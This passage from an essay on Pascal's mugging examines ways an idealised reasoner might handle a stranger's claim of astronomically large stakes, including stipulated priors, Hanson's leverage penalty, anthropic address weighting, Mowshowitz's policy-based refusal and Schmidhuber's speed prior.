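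Similarly, suppose someone gives a prior of 10^−100 to an event they described in advance, then receives evidence of 10^10 to one in its favour. They shouldn't settle on a probability of 10^−90, but should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks or the prior was a mistake. Yudkowsky insists that they have to see the evidence first, because they don't expect to see it.

This is how a sensible person reacts to a shock, and it breaks the link between what would persuade the agent and what it believes today. But it also makes the agent incoherent, and a bookmaker who knew about the planned revision could exploit that. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the sky will open and practically no chance that the sky will open and the stranger is honest, but would put his honesty at 50% if the sky did open. The bookmaker buys from the agent, for next to nothing,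 a ticket that pays $1 if both things happen. He also sells the agent a ticket that pays 25 cents if the sky opens, at a price the agent considers fair. If the sky stays shut, the agent has lost a tiny fraction of a cent. If the sky opens, the agent collects 25 cents, then buys back the first ticket for 50 cents, which it now considers fair, and has lost 25 cents overall.

Yudkowsky admits the incoherence and thinks it acceptable in a reasoner with limited computing power. That is a good defence for someone who has never considered the case, but a weaker one for an agent designed to make the revision, as he proposes, because such an agent can foresee what it will do. He also concedes that the rule for revising is not fully specified.

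An agent that admits its prior may be wrong can also allow for that now. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* discusses an election model that gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Forecasters, programmers and website staff all make serious mistakes more often than once in a billion times, so a reader should assign the win a lower probability than the model does. Likewise, if the rule behind a stipulated probability has a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and the stranger has a 10^−300 chance of being honest if the rule is wrong, the overall probability that the stranger is honest is at least 10^−309.

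Yudkowsky agrees that he couldn't make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only about once. He denies that this raises the probability of any particular statement, because the probabilities of all the possible statements would then add up to more than 1. He is right about arbitrary statements. There are 10^100 strings of a hundred digits, so the probabilities that a machine will print each one must average 10^−100 or less. But the stranger's story is short, and there are few enough short stories that each could have a probability far above one over a googolplex.

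### Evidence with no upper limit

One can also defend a tiny prior by denying that there is a fixed limit on how strongly a lifetime of evidence can support a hypothesis. Under the laws of probability, an observation can be arbitrarily improbable if a hypothesis is false, so its likelihood ratio can be arbitrarily large. An agent could assign a probability of only one in 3↑↑↑3 to the sky opening if the stranger is lying, and seeing it open would then be enough to convince the agent that the stranger is telling the truth.

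To hold that view, the agent must be equally certain that no hoax or hallucination could produce the same sight. The agent in Yudkowsky's dialogue thinks no one can be that certain, because the chance that its neurons would spontaneously rearrange themselves to fake the evidence is always higher than one over a googolplex. The universal prior sets a similar limit. For any n bits of observations, there is a program that contains them and simulates no victims, so the prior gives those observations a probability of at least about 2^−n even if the stranger is lying. Apart from small corrections, n bits of observation can therefore provide at most n bits of evidence that he is honest. An agent that wants more evidence has to make a second stipulation, as extreme as the first, about what it could see in worlds where he is lying.

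### What a refusal reveals

Stipulating a tiny probability looks like choosing a belief to suit an action. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky criticises a common way of setting such a probability. People list the steps that must all go right for an action to matter, multiply their probabilities, and leave out other ways it might matter. He thinks such arguments could have led the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard to wrongly assign probabilities far below ten percent.

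*Pascal's Muggle*, though, argues that a person who refuses is already committed to the low probability. Since the stranger's chances of saving and killing N people won't cancel exactly, it argues, someone who walks away without weighing them must put both at about 1/N or less. It calls this a "revealed belief".

A related view, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, is that probabilities describe choices. Giving A a higher probability than B means preferring to win a prize if A happens over winning the same prize if B happens. On this view, an agent that stipulates a tiny probability is only announcing how it will act, so it has no separate belief that could be unjustified.

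But a refusal reflects both probabilities and utilities. Someone whose utility levels off at around 10^10 lives can refuse while giving the stranger a probability of 10^−16. Someone who ignores remote chances may have no definite probability for his story at all. People's other choices can help distinguish these explanations, and they count against the tiny probability. Most people who would refuse in the alley would take the stranger's promise seriously once the sky had opened, and would accept well-tested equations for dark energy without first checking how many descendants the equations allowed. If probabilities are meant to describe choices, one over a googolplex is too low to fit these. An agent that still wants a penalty of that size needs a reason to think it is correct, such as the economist Robin Hanson's argument that very few people can ever be in a position to affect so many others.

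## Adding penalties for influence and running time

Hanson made his argument in a comment under Yudkowsky's 2007 post, and *Pascal's Muggle* develops it as the leverage penalty. Very few people can ever control the fate of N others, so a randomly chosen person is unlikely to be one of them, and the probability shrinks as N grows. An agent that knows nothing yet about its own place in the world should assign itself the same probability.

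### How many people can decide a million fates

Yudkowsky quantifies this using two generous limits. He assumes that at most ten people can share sole responsibility for an event, and that at most ten such events can largely settle how someone's life turns out. Each person then has at most 100 deciders, so a world of M people contains at most 100 × M pairs of a decider and a person whose fate they decide. Anyone who decides N fates accounts for N of those pairs, so there can be at most 100 × M ÷ N such people. A random person's chance of being one is therefore at most 100/N. In a world of a billion people, no more than 100,000 could each decide the fate of a million others. For numbers as large as the stranger's, the factor of 100 is negligible, so the chance is effectively 1/N.

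A stipulated prior of 1/N looks the same as Hanson's, but Hanson's lowers the probability of a position in the world, not of the world itself. Under Hanson's version, the physicist who rejected her colleague's equations for dark energy could accept them, along with the googolplex future people they allow. But if even one in 2^(10^12) of those people hallucinates a lifetime exactly like hers, the number who do is still, for practical purposes, a googolplex. She would therefore conclude that she is almost certainly one of the people hallucinating and not an early human on whom the others depend.

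### A sum that stays finite

Suppose that the shortest program for a hypothesis has K bits and that the hypothesis puts N people's fates in the agent's hands. With both penalties its prior is at most 2^−K/N. If the agent's utility is at most c units per person, the hypothesis adds no more to the expected-utility sum than

(2^−K/N) × (c × N) = c × 2^−K

By Kraft's inequality, these amounts add up to at most c over all hypotheses. If the agent then observes an event E to which it had given probability P(E), each hypothesis becomes at most 1/P(E) times as probable, so the sum is still bounded, by c/P(E).

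De Blanc's theorem does not apply, because it needs a computable lower bound on the prior, and this prior has none when N can be as large as the output of a busy beaver program. The penalty is also selective, so the agent can read a number off the flashing beacon in the earlier example as quickly as anyone else, since nobody's fate depends on it.

The leverage penalty is not enough without the complexity penalty. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that gives the stranger's offer to save 3↑↑↑3 people a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3. The agent calculates that five dollars saves one life on average, which is a good price, and haggles until the stranger agrees to save a five-hundredth as many people for a penny. The probability is then five hundred times higher, so a penny saves one life on average. The expected number of lives saved, summed over all possible offers, is also infinite, because saving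 N people with probability 1/N contributes one life for every N. The probabilities 1/N also have an infinite sum. Shrinking them to c/(N × (log₂ N)²) makes their sum finite, but the contributions are then c/(log₂ N)², which still add up to infinity.

### Paying for evidence

An agent with a leverage penalty responds to the stranger's evidence and ignores the size of his promise. The agent that paid after the sky opened behaved this way, but its penalty beyond 1/N was small. If an honest stranger takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a liar, the expected value of the offer starts at 2^−1,000 of a life, and the agent needs about 990 bits of evidence to raise it to a thousandth of a life. The opening sky, at a billion to one, provides only 30. Eyes deliver 990 bits in a thousandth of a second, but those bits count as evidence only to the extent that a hoax or a hallucination would not have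 produced the same sight, and nobody can put the chance that one would anywhere near 2^−990. So the combined penalty can bring back some of the stubbornness that made the stipulated prior unattractive, this time because of the story's complexity rather than the number of lives.

Even an agent that pays has peculiar beliefs. Suppose that, after opening the sky, the stranger says that if he is telling the truth about the lives, an obscure horse will win tomorrow's race. Most people would then think the horse a little more likely to win. The agent would not, because it remains almost certain that he is lying about the lives. It gives him five dollars because of what he claims but won't bet a penny on the horse at a thousand to one. Critics of the penalty infer that it can't be why people refuse the stranger, and that people refuse because their utility levels off as the stakes grow, though ignoring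 remote chances would also explain a refusal.

### Earth and 10^80 future lives

A less exotic case tests whether the penalty rules out too much. The galaxies that humanity could reach contain around 10^80 atoms, and Yudkowsky loosely supposes that they could support 10^80 centuries of life. If humanity's survival depends on the roughly 10^11 people who have lived so far, they are jointly responsible for all of that future life. He estimates that the leverage penalty gives a prior of around 10^−68 to being a person in that position.

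That is only about 226 bits. About 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries of life include the experience of seeing an ordinary room on Earth. Taken at face value, that experience gives a likelihood ratio of 10^69, which is enough to overcome the penalty. Someone who thinks they are among the 10,000 people who contribute most to preventing extinction needs a further factor of 10^7, or 23 bits, so nearly all the improbability comes from being on Earth at all. Yudkowsky objects to people who accept the low prior and then dismiss every piece of evidence against it as possible self-delusion, since by that standard they should also doubt that they live on Earth.

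This calculation compares places within one large universe. It doesn't compare the large universe with a small one, which turns out to be harder.

### The price of an address

The agent would not need to assume the 1/N factor if program length already implied it. The universal prior assigns probabilities to observations. One kind of program that produces an agent's observations first generates a world and then picks out one observer in it. In the late 1990s, Wei Dai proposed reasoning about one's own position in this way, an approach known as UDASSA (the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption). He has since rejected it.

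To pick out one observer among N, the program needs an address. The addresses have to form a prefix-free set, so by Kraft's inequality their weights add up to at most 1, and fewer than about one observer in 1,000 can have an address more than ten bits shorter than log₂ N. A typical observer in a world with a K-bit program therefore has a weight of about

2^−K × 2^−log₂ N = 2^−K/N

which is exactly the combined penalty.

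But the person who decides everyone else's fate is not a typical observer, because "the one whose choice settles what happens to all the others" is itself an address. A program could find this person by running the world, changing each inhabitant's choices in turn and comparing the results. That might take 1,000 bits or a million, but the number doesn't grow with N. There may be an even shorter address, because the program for the world already has to specify where the stranger appears and could use the same information to locate his victim. If the address takes C bits, the expected stakes are N × 2^−(K + C), and a large enough N overwhelms the prior again. The same problem arose with numbers, since most take about log₂ N bits to specify but the ones that strangers mention take fewer.

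Favouring people with short addresses also has odd results when nothing is at stake. Suppose a million people wake in identical rooms, numbered 1 to 1,000,000 on the outside, and the program finds each of them by room number. In the code that adds a marker bit after each binary digit, 1 takes two bits and 1,000,000 takes 40. Each person should then consider room 1 about 275 billion times as likely as room 1,000,000. If they all bet that they are in room 1, only one of them wins. It is also far from clear that the shortest program for anyone's observations divides into a world and an address, so these numbers could be wrong in ways nobody can check.

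An agent can avoid all this by dividing each world's probability equally among its inhabitants. That restores the leverage penalty, but equal division is a version of the principle of indifference, and the agent has to add it to the universal prior as a separate assumption. Equal division also fails when a world has infinitely many people. Unequal weights based on the lengths of people's addresses still work in that case, because they have a finite sum.

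### Bystanders and lottery winners

A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* imagined bystanders overhearing the offer. They can't affect the N lives, so perhaps they may believe the stranger while the person he is talking to may not. It would be absurd for their beliefs to differ when they have all seen the same things. It would be stranger still if a bystander made the story N times less probable by stepping forward to help.

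The answer is to apply the penalty to everyone's location. If only one person in N ever decides so much, only a few in N ever stand beside that person, and the stranger is also one person among N. All of them should consider the scene almost equally unlikely. Someone who replied to the reader's comment thought this was roughly what Hanson had proposed.

The discussion continued with an argument against any special penalty, based on a lottery on an enormous planet. In a version with smaller numbers, a trillion people hold tickets, one of them wins, and an official visits the winner to check an identity card. Pranksters dressed as officials also visit one ticket holder in a million. Someone visited by an apparent official should put the chance of having won at about one in a million, because there are a million pranks and one real visit. Without the pranks, the visit would be proof of winning,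 even though the prior was one in a trillion.

Bayes' rule gives the same result, since prior odds of 1 to a trillion multiplied by a likelihood ratio of a million are 1 to a million. So the lottery illustrates the leverage penalty more than it refutes it. Evidence can overcome a tiny prior if false signs of being special are rare enough. Suppose that, of N people, one meets an honest stranger and a fraction f meet lying ones. The odds of honesty are then 1 to f × N, and no realistic f is small enough to make honesty likely when N is a googolplex.

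But a hypothesis can also include no liars. In a world where only one person in N ever hears such an offer, anyone who hears it knows for certain they are that person. The penalty then comes only from comparing that world with smaller ones, where a much larger share of the population hears the offer.

### Stakes other than lives

Hanson's counting works because the agent could have been any of the people at stake. But suppose an agent values statues and the stranger offers to carve 3↑↑↑3 of them. The world might contain only ten people, so the agent's chance of being the one he asks is 1/10. Yudkowsky suggests counting every node in the network of causes and effects, whether or not it is a person. Each statue contains many nodes, and a random node rarely determines what happens to 3↑↑↑3 others, so the probability is tiny again. But it is less obvious why an agent should reason as if it might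 have been part of a statue.

A promise of 3↑↑↑3 happy years for the agent alone raises a similar problem, and counting moments of life deals with it fairly well. Almost every moment of such a long life would come after the decision, so an agent should be surprised to find itself at the beginning. Counting moments doesn't help with a promise of a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as normal, unless greater intensity takes more computation.

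In another case from the comments, the being runs simulated civilisations one after another and makes the same offer to selected people in each. Five dollars will keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. If one person in a billion receives the offer, positions with this much influence are not rare. The case breaks Hanson's assumption that each life has only a few deciders, since a googolplex of earlier refusals could affect the same simulation. Measuring influence in units of welfare could repair the penalty. If the difference between the best and worst versions of a life has a limit, a life can contain only a limited number of separate harms, however many people could have prevented them. Replying to the essay, Hanson expected that people would soon think of more scenarios to upset the solution.

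### Comparing worlds of different sizes

Seeing a room on Earth is evidence, at 10^69 to 1, that one is on Earth rather than elsewhere in a universe with 10^80 centuries of life. But it is no evidence against a small universe, in which humanity dies out soon and only the first 10^11 of those centuries happen, because that universe contains the same room. A random person would be on early Earth with probability 10^−69 in the large universe and 1 in the small one, so by this reasoning, finding oneself here favours extinction by 10^69 to 1. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument, and an agent that divides each world's probability among its inhabitants must accept something like it. Yudkowsky admitted that he worried about what his proposal implied for such problems.

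One way out is the self-indication assumption, which multiplies a world's prior by the number of people in it, on the grounds that a larger population includes more people the agent could be. The large universe gains a factor of 10^69, so the two are equally probable again. But the honest stranger's world also gains a factor of N, which cancels its leverage penalty relative to small worlds.

A similar problem arises if the agent chooses a policy in advance instead of asking which person it is. Suppose it has N copies, all of whom will make the same decision if a stranger approaches. In one possible world, the stranger is honest, approaches just one copy, and will kill the others unless that copy pays. The policy covers every copy, so the agent can't discount the stakes by the chance of being the one approached. The table compares this world with others, counting five dollars as a thousandth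 of a life.

| World | Result of a policy of paying |
|---|---|
| N copies, and an honest being approaches one | Saves N lives |
| N copies, and one in ten billion meets an ordinary liar | Wastes the equivalent of 10^−13 × N lives |
| N² copies, and honest beings approach N of them with N lives at stake each time | Saves N² lives |
| N² copies, and one in ten billion meets an ordinary liar | Wastes the equivalent of 10^−13 × N² lives |

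The agent should refuse if the world in the second row is more than 10^13 times as probable as the one in the first, a difference of only 43 bits. The third row reverses this, because an extra factor of N outweighs any fixed difference in program length. The fourth row reverses it again, and the pattern continues with N³ copies. The expected value of paying behaves like 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., whose partial sums do not converge.

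The proof that the sum is finite depends on how the agent treats its own existence. It works if the agent sees itself as one random inhabitant of a world whose probability doesn't increase with its population. It fails if the agent adds up a policy's effects on everybody, because the leverage penalty limits the average influence per person but not the number of people.

*Pascal's Muggle* describes a reality in which the penalty would be right. Every possible program runs, and each world receives a share of "magical reality fluid" equal to 2^−K, which its inhabitants split between them. Yudkowsky chose the silly name to mark his own confusion. When readers objected that this picture could not be tested, he replied that he mainly wanted to show that the two penalties were consistent with each other. They are, but if a life matters in proportion to its share, all the lives in all the worlds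 together are worth at most one unit, and the agent has a bounded utility function. If every life matters equally whatever its share, the total diverges as before.

### Refusing as a policy

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the leverage penalty "a crude hack" in *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*. He would refuse the stranger while giving his claim a probability much higher than five in a googolplex, because a disposition to pay attracts people who exploit it. Muggers carry guns, for example, because victims pay people with guns, and they would carry bananas if victims paid for that too.

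Mowshowitz would pay once the sky has opened. A being who can do that has easier ways to get five dollars, so the display would be a poor strategy for a liar, and paying for it doesn't encourage anyone else to try. He would replace the penalty with two rules. The agent should not give a claim more weight just because someone states a larger number, and it should remember that situations often seem to offer high leverage when they don't. He still wants the agent to care more about 20,000 birds than 2,000 if it can check the numbers.

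This is good advice for people, but it doesn't help an agent that values every life equally. A commenter pointed out that attracting more muggers costs money in the ordinary world, and that a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs any such cost. Another added that such an agent would keep paying every fraud who turned up, because one of them might be honest. Mowshowitz replied that the decision also affects agents in other worlds who reason the same way, including the beings who run the simulations. He then suggested a simpler answer, which again uses a very low prior. Before meeting any such stranger, he treats honest ones as too improbable to be an important source of value. He allows himself to abandon that prior when someone makes the claim, but he keeps the policy he chose beforehand and accepts that this is inconsistent.

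### Charging for running time

A penalty on running time also makes the honest stranger's world improbable, because an ordinary computer needs at least N steps to simulate N people. A prior inversely proportional to the number of steps therefore falls at least as fast as 1/N. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). He wanted predictions that a computer could make, and he postulated that everything that takes longer than t to compute should have a total probability inversely proportional to t.

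His definition uses a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program p of up to i bits runs for 2^(i − |p|) steps, so shorter programs get more time. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and receives half the probability. The speed prior of a string x is

S(x) = Σ 2^−i × Σ 2^−|p|

where the outer sum runs over the phases and the inner sum over the programs whose output starts with x within their allotted time. A program of L bits that needs T steps first succeeds in phase L + log₂ T. Its total weight is therefore about 2^−2L/T, since each bit of length both delays the program and makes it less likely to come up at random. Leonid Levin's earlier measure of complexity counts length once:

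Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ (running time of p) : U(p) = x }

By this measure, doubling a program's running time adds the same penalty as lengthening it by one bit. A 100-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps, about a trillion, has the same total penalty as a 140-bit program that runs for one step.

Suppose then that each program has a weight of 2^−L/T and that no outcome is worth more than c units per step. A program contributes at most

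(2^−L/T) × (c × T) = c × 2^−L

and the sum over all programs is at most c. A reader of *Pascal’s Mugging* thought that a speed prior would make the probability fall enormously faster than the stakes rise, but that reader divided by 2 for every step. Schmidhuber's prior divides by 2 only when the number of steps doubles, which is just enough.

A running-time penalty is not enough when a short output can represent a vast utility. Suppose an agent's utility is the number shown on a screen. A program can print two threes with n arrows between them in roughly n steps, using perhaps 100 + 8n bits. As n increases, the program's weight falls exponentially, but the utility grows much faster, from 3↑3 to 3↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑3, so the expected utility diverges. An agent that accepts the stranger's claim about how much utility is at stake has the same problem.

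Like a fixed cutoff on running time, the speed prior does not account for victims whom a program simulates only after the conversation, because S(x) counts steps only until the program has printed x. One could penalize the entire run instead, but then a universe that never ends would have infinite running time and a prior of zero, whatever its inhabitants observed.

The speed prior has limited guarantees as a predictor. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that Schmidhuber's version learns to predict any deterministic sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. They left open how well it predicts random sequences, but designed a variant that can predict them if a program can estimate the probabilities in polynomial time. A computer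 can calculate this variant, though in the worst case the time grows as an exponential of an exponential. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a version that needs less computation, with programs of fixed length and a fixed time limit, but this version isn't guaranteed to approach the full prior.

The speed prior also leads to conservative expectations. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) compares the probabilities that several priors assign to finding a shorter description of some data by searching longer. Under the speed prior, that probability is approximately zero. An agent with this prior would expect never to find a simple law whose consequences take a very long time to compute.

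### Real galaxies and a painted backdrop

In the original post, Yudkowsky considered penalties on time and memory, which he called a hack that solves the problem, but he asked whether they were true. An agent with such a prior might conclude that distant galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, or that the universe is a rough simulation of its own mind, because either would take less computation than real physics. The leverage penalty doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't lower the probability of galaxies that the agent can't influence.

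The running-time penalty for real galaxies may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose that a simulation needs one step per second for each of 10^80 atoms, over the 4 × 10^17 seconds since the Big Bang. Its penalty is about 324 bits, compared with about 81 bits for simulating one brain for a century at 10^15 steps per second. The backdrop therefore reduces the penalty by about 240 bits, but its program has to predict where people will point their telescopes, generate what they see, and keep the results consistent. If the extra code takes more than 240 bits, as it easily might, the agent should believe that the galaxies are real.

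Quantum mechanics undermines this reply. With every known general method, the time an ordinary computer needs to simulate interacting quantum particles grows exponentially with their number. Simulating a thousand particles can take around 2^1,000 steps, which adds a penalty of 1,000 bits, and 10^80 particles would add about 10^80 bits. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* concluded that a time penalty practically forces an agent to believe either that quantum mechanics is wrong or that P = BQP, meaning that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. The agent would bet heavily against a large quantum computer ever working as physicists expect, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a rule whose appeal was that it made predictions feasible to compute.

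One could measure time on a quantum computer instead, but running time depends on the choice of machine much more than program length does. Translating a program from one machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits to its length, but can square the number of steps or worse. On a machine that doubled its processors at every step, T steps could simulate 2^T people. The prior would fall as 1/T while the stakes grew as 2^T, so the stranger's claim would again dominate the expected utility calculation. Penalizing memory use has a similar problem. A computer can simulate N people one after another in the same memory, with only about log₂ N extra bits to keep count, so a prior inversely proportional to memory would fall much too slowly.

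### Which numbers an agent could defend

Schmidhuber's rule meets the requirement that a principled prior should follow from a general rule. It wasn't devised to justify not paying the stranger five dollars, and anyone could have applied it to lottery tickets and physical theories before the stranger appeared. But it does badly on uniqueness, because the choice of machine can determine whether the expected-utility sum converges.

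The speed prior's best feature is that a computer can put an upper limit on its probabilities. All the phases after phase i have a combined weight of at most 2^−i. A computer could therefore find the speed prior of any string to within 10^−13 by running the first 44 phases, which takes at most 2^45 steps, or about ten hours at a billion steps per second. *The New AI* describes a general method that uses this limit to predict to any desired accuracy. But an agent that has already observed x needs to divide by S(x), the speed prior of x, and the speed prior of everything an agent has observed is certainly below 2^−1,000. Even if S(x) were about 2^−1,000, the computer would have to go beyond phase 1,000, which would take around 2^1,000 steps.

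The leverage penalty is no easier to calculate exactly. The agent would need K, which is uncomputable, and N, which it could learn in general only by running the program to the end. But the agent needs only a rough estimate to decide about the stranger. With both penalties, his offer is worth about 2^−D of a life, where D is the number of extra bits in the honest story. The agent should refuse if D is more than about 10, so two agents whose languages give D as 600 and 1,000 would both refuse. Without the leverage penalty, they could have disagreed about which choice risked 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

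This makes the leverage penalty the more useful of the two, if the agent has a reason to accept it. Hanson's counting is general and doesn't depend on what the agent would like to do. But the agent must also decide who it could have been, and must not give a world extra weight for having more people. Program length doesn't settle either question, and an agent that does give more populous worlds extra weight is back to a sum that doesn't converge.
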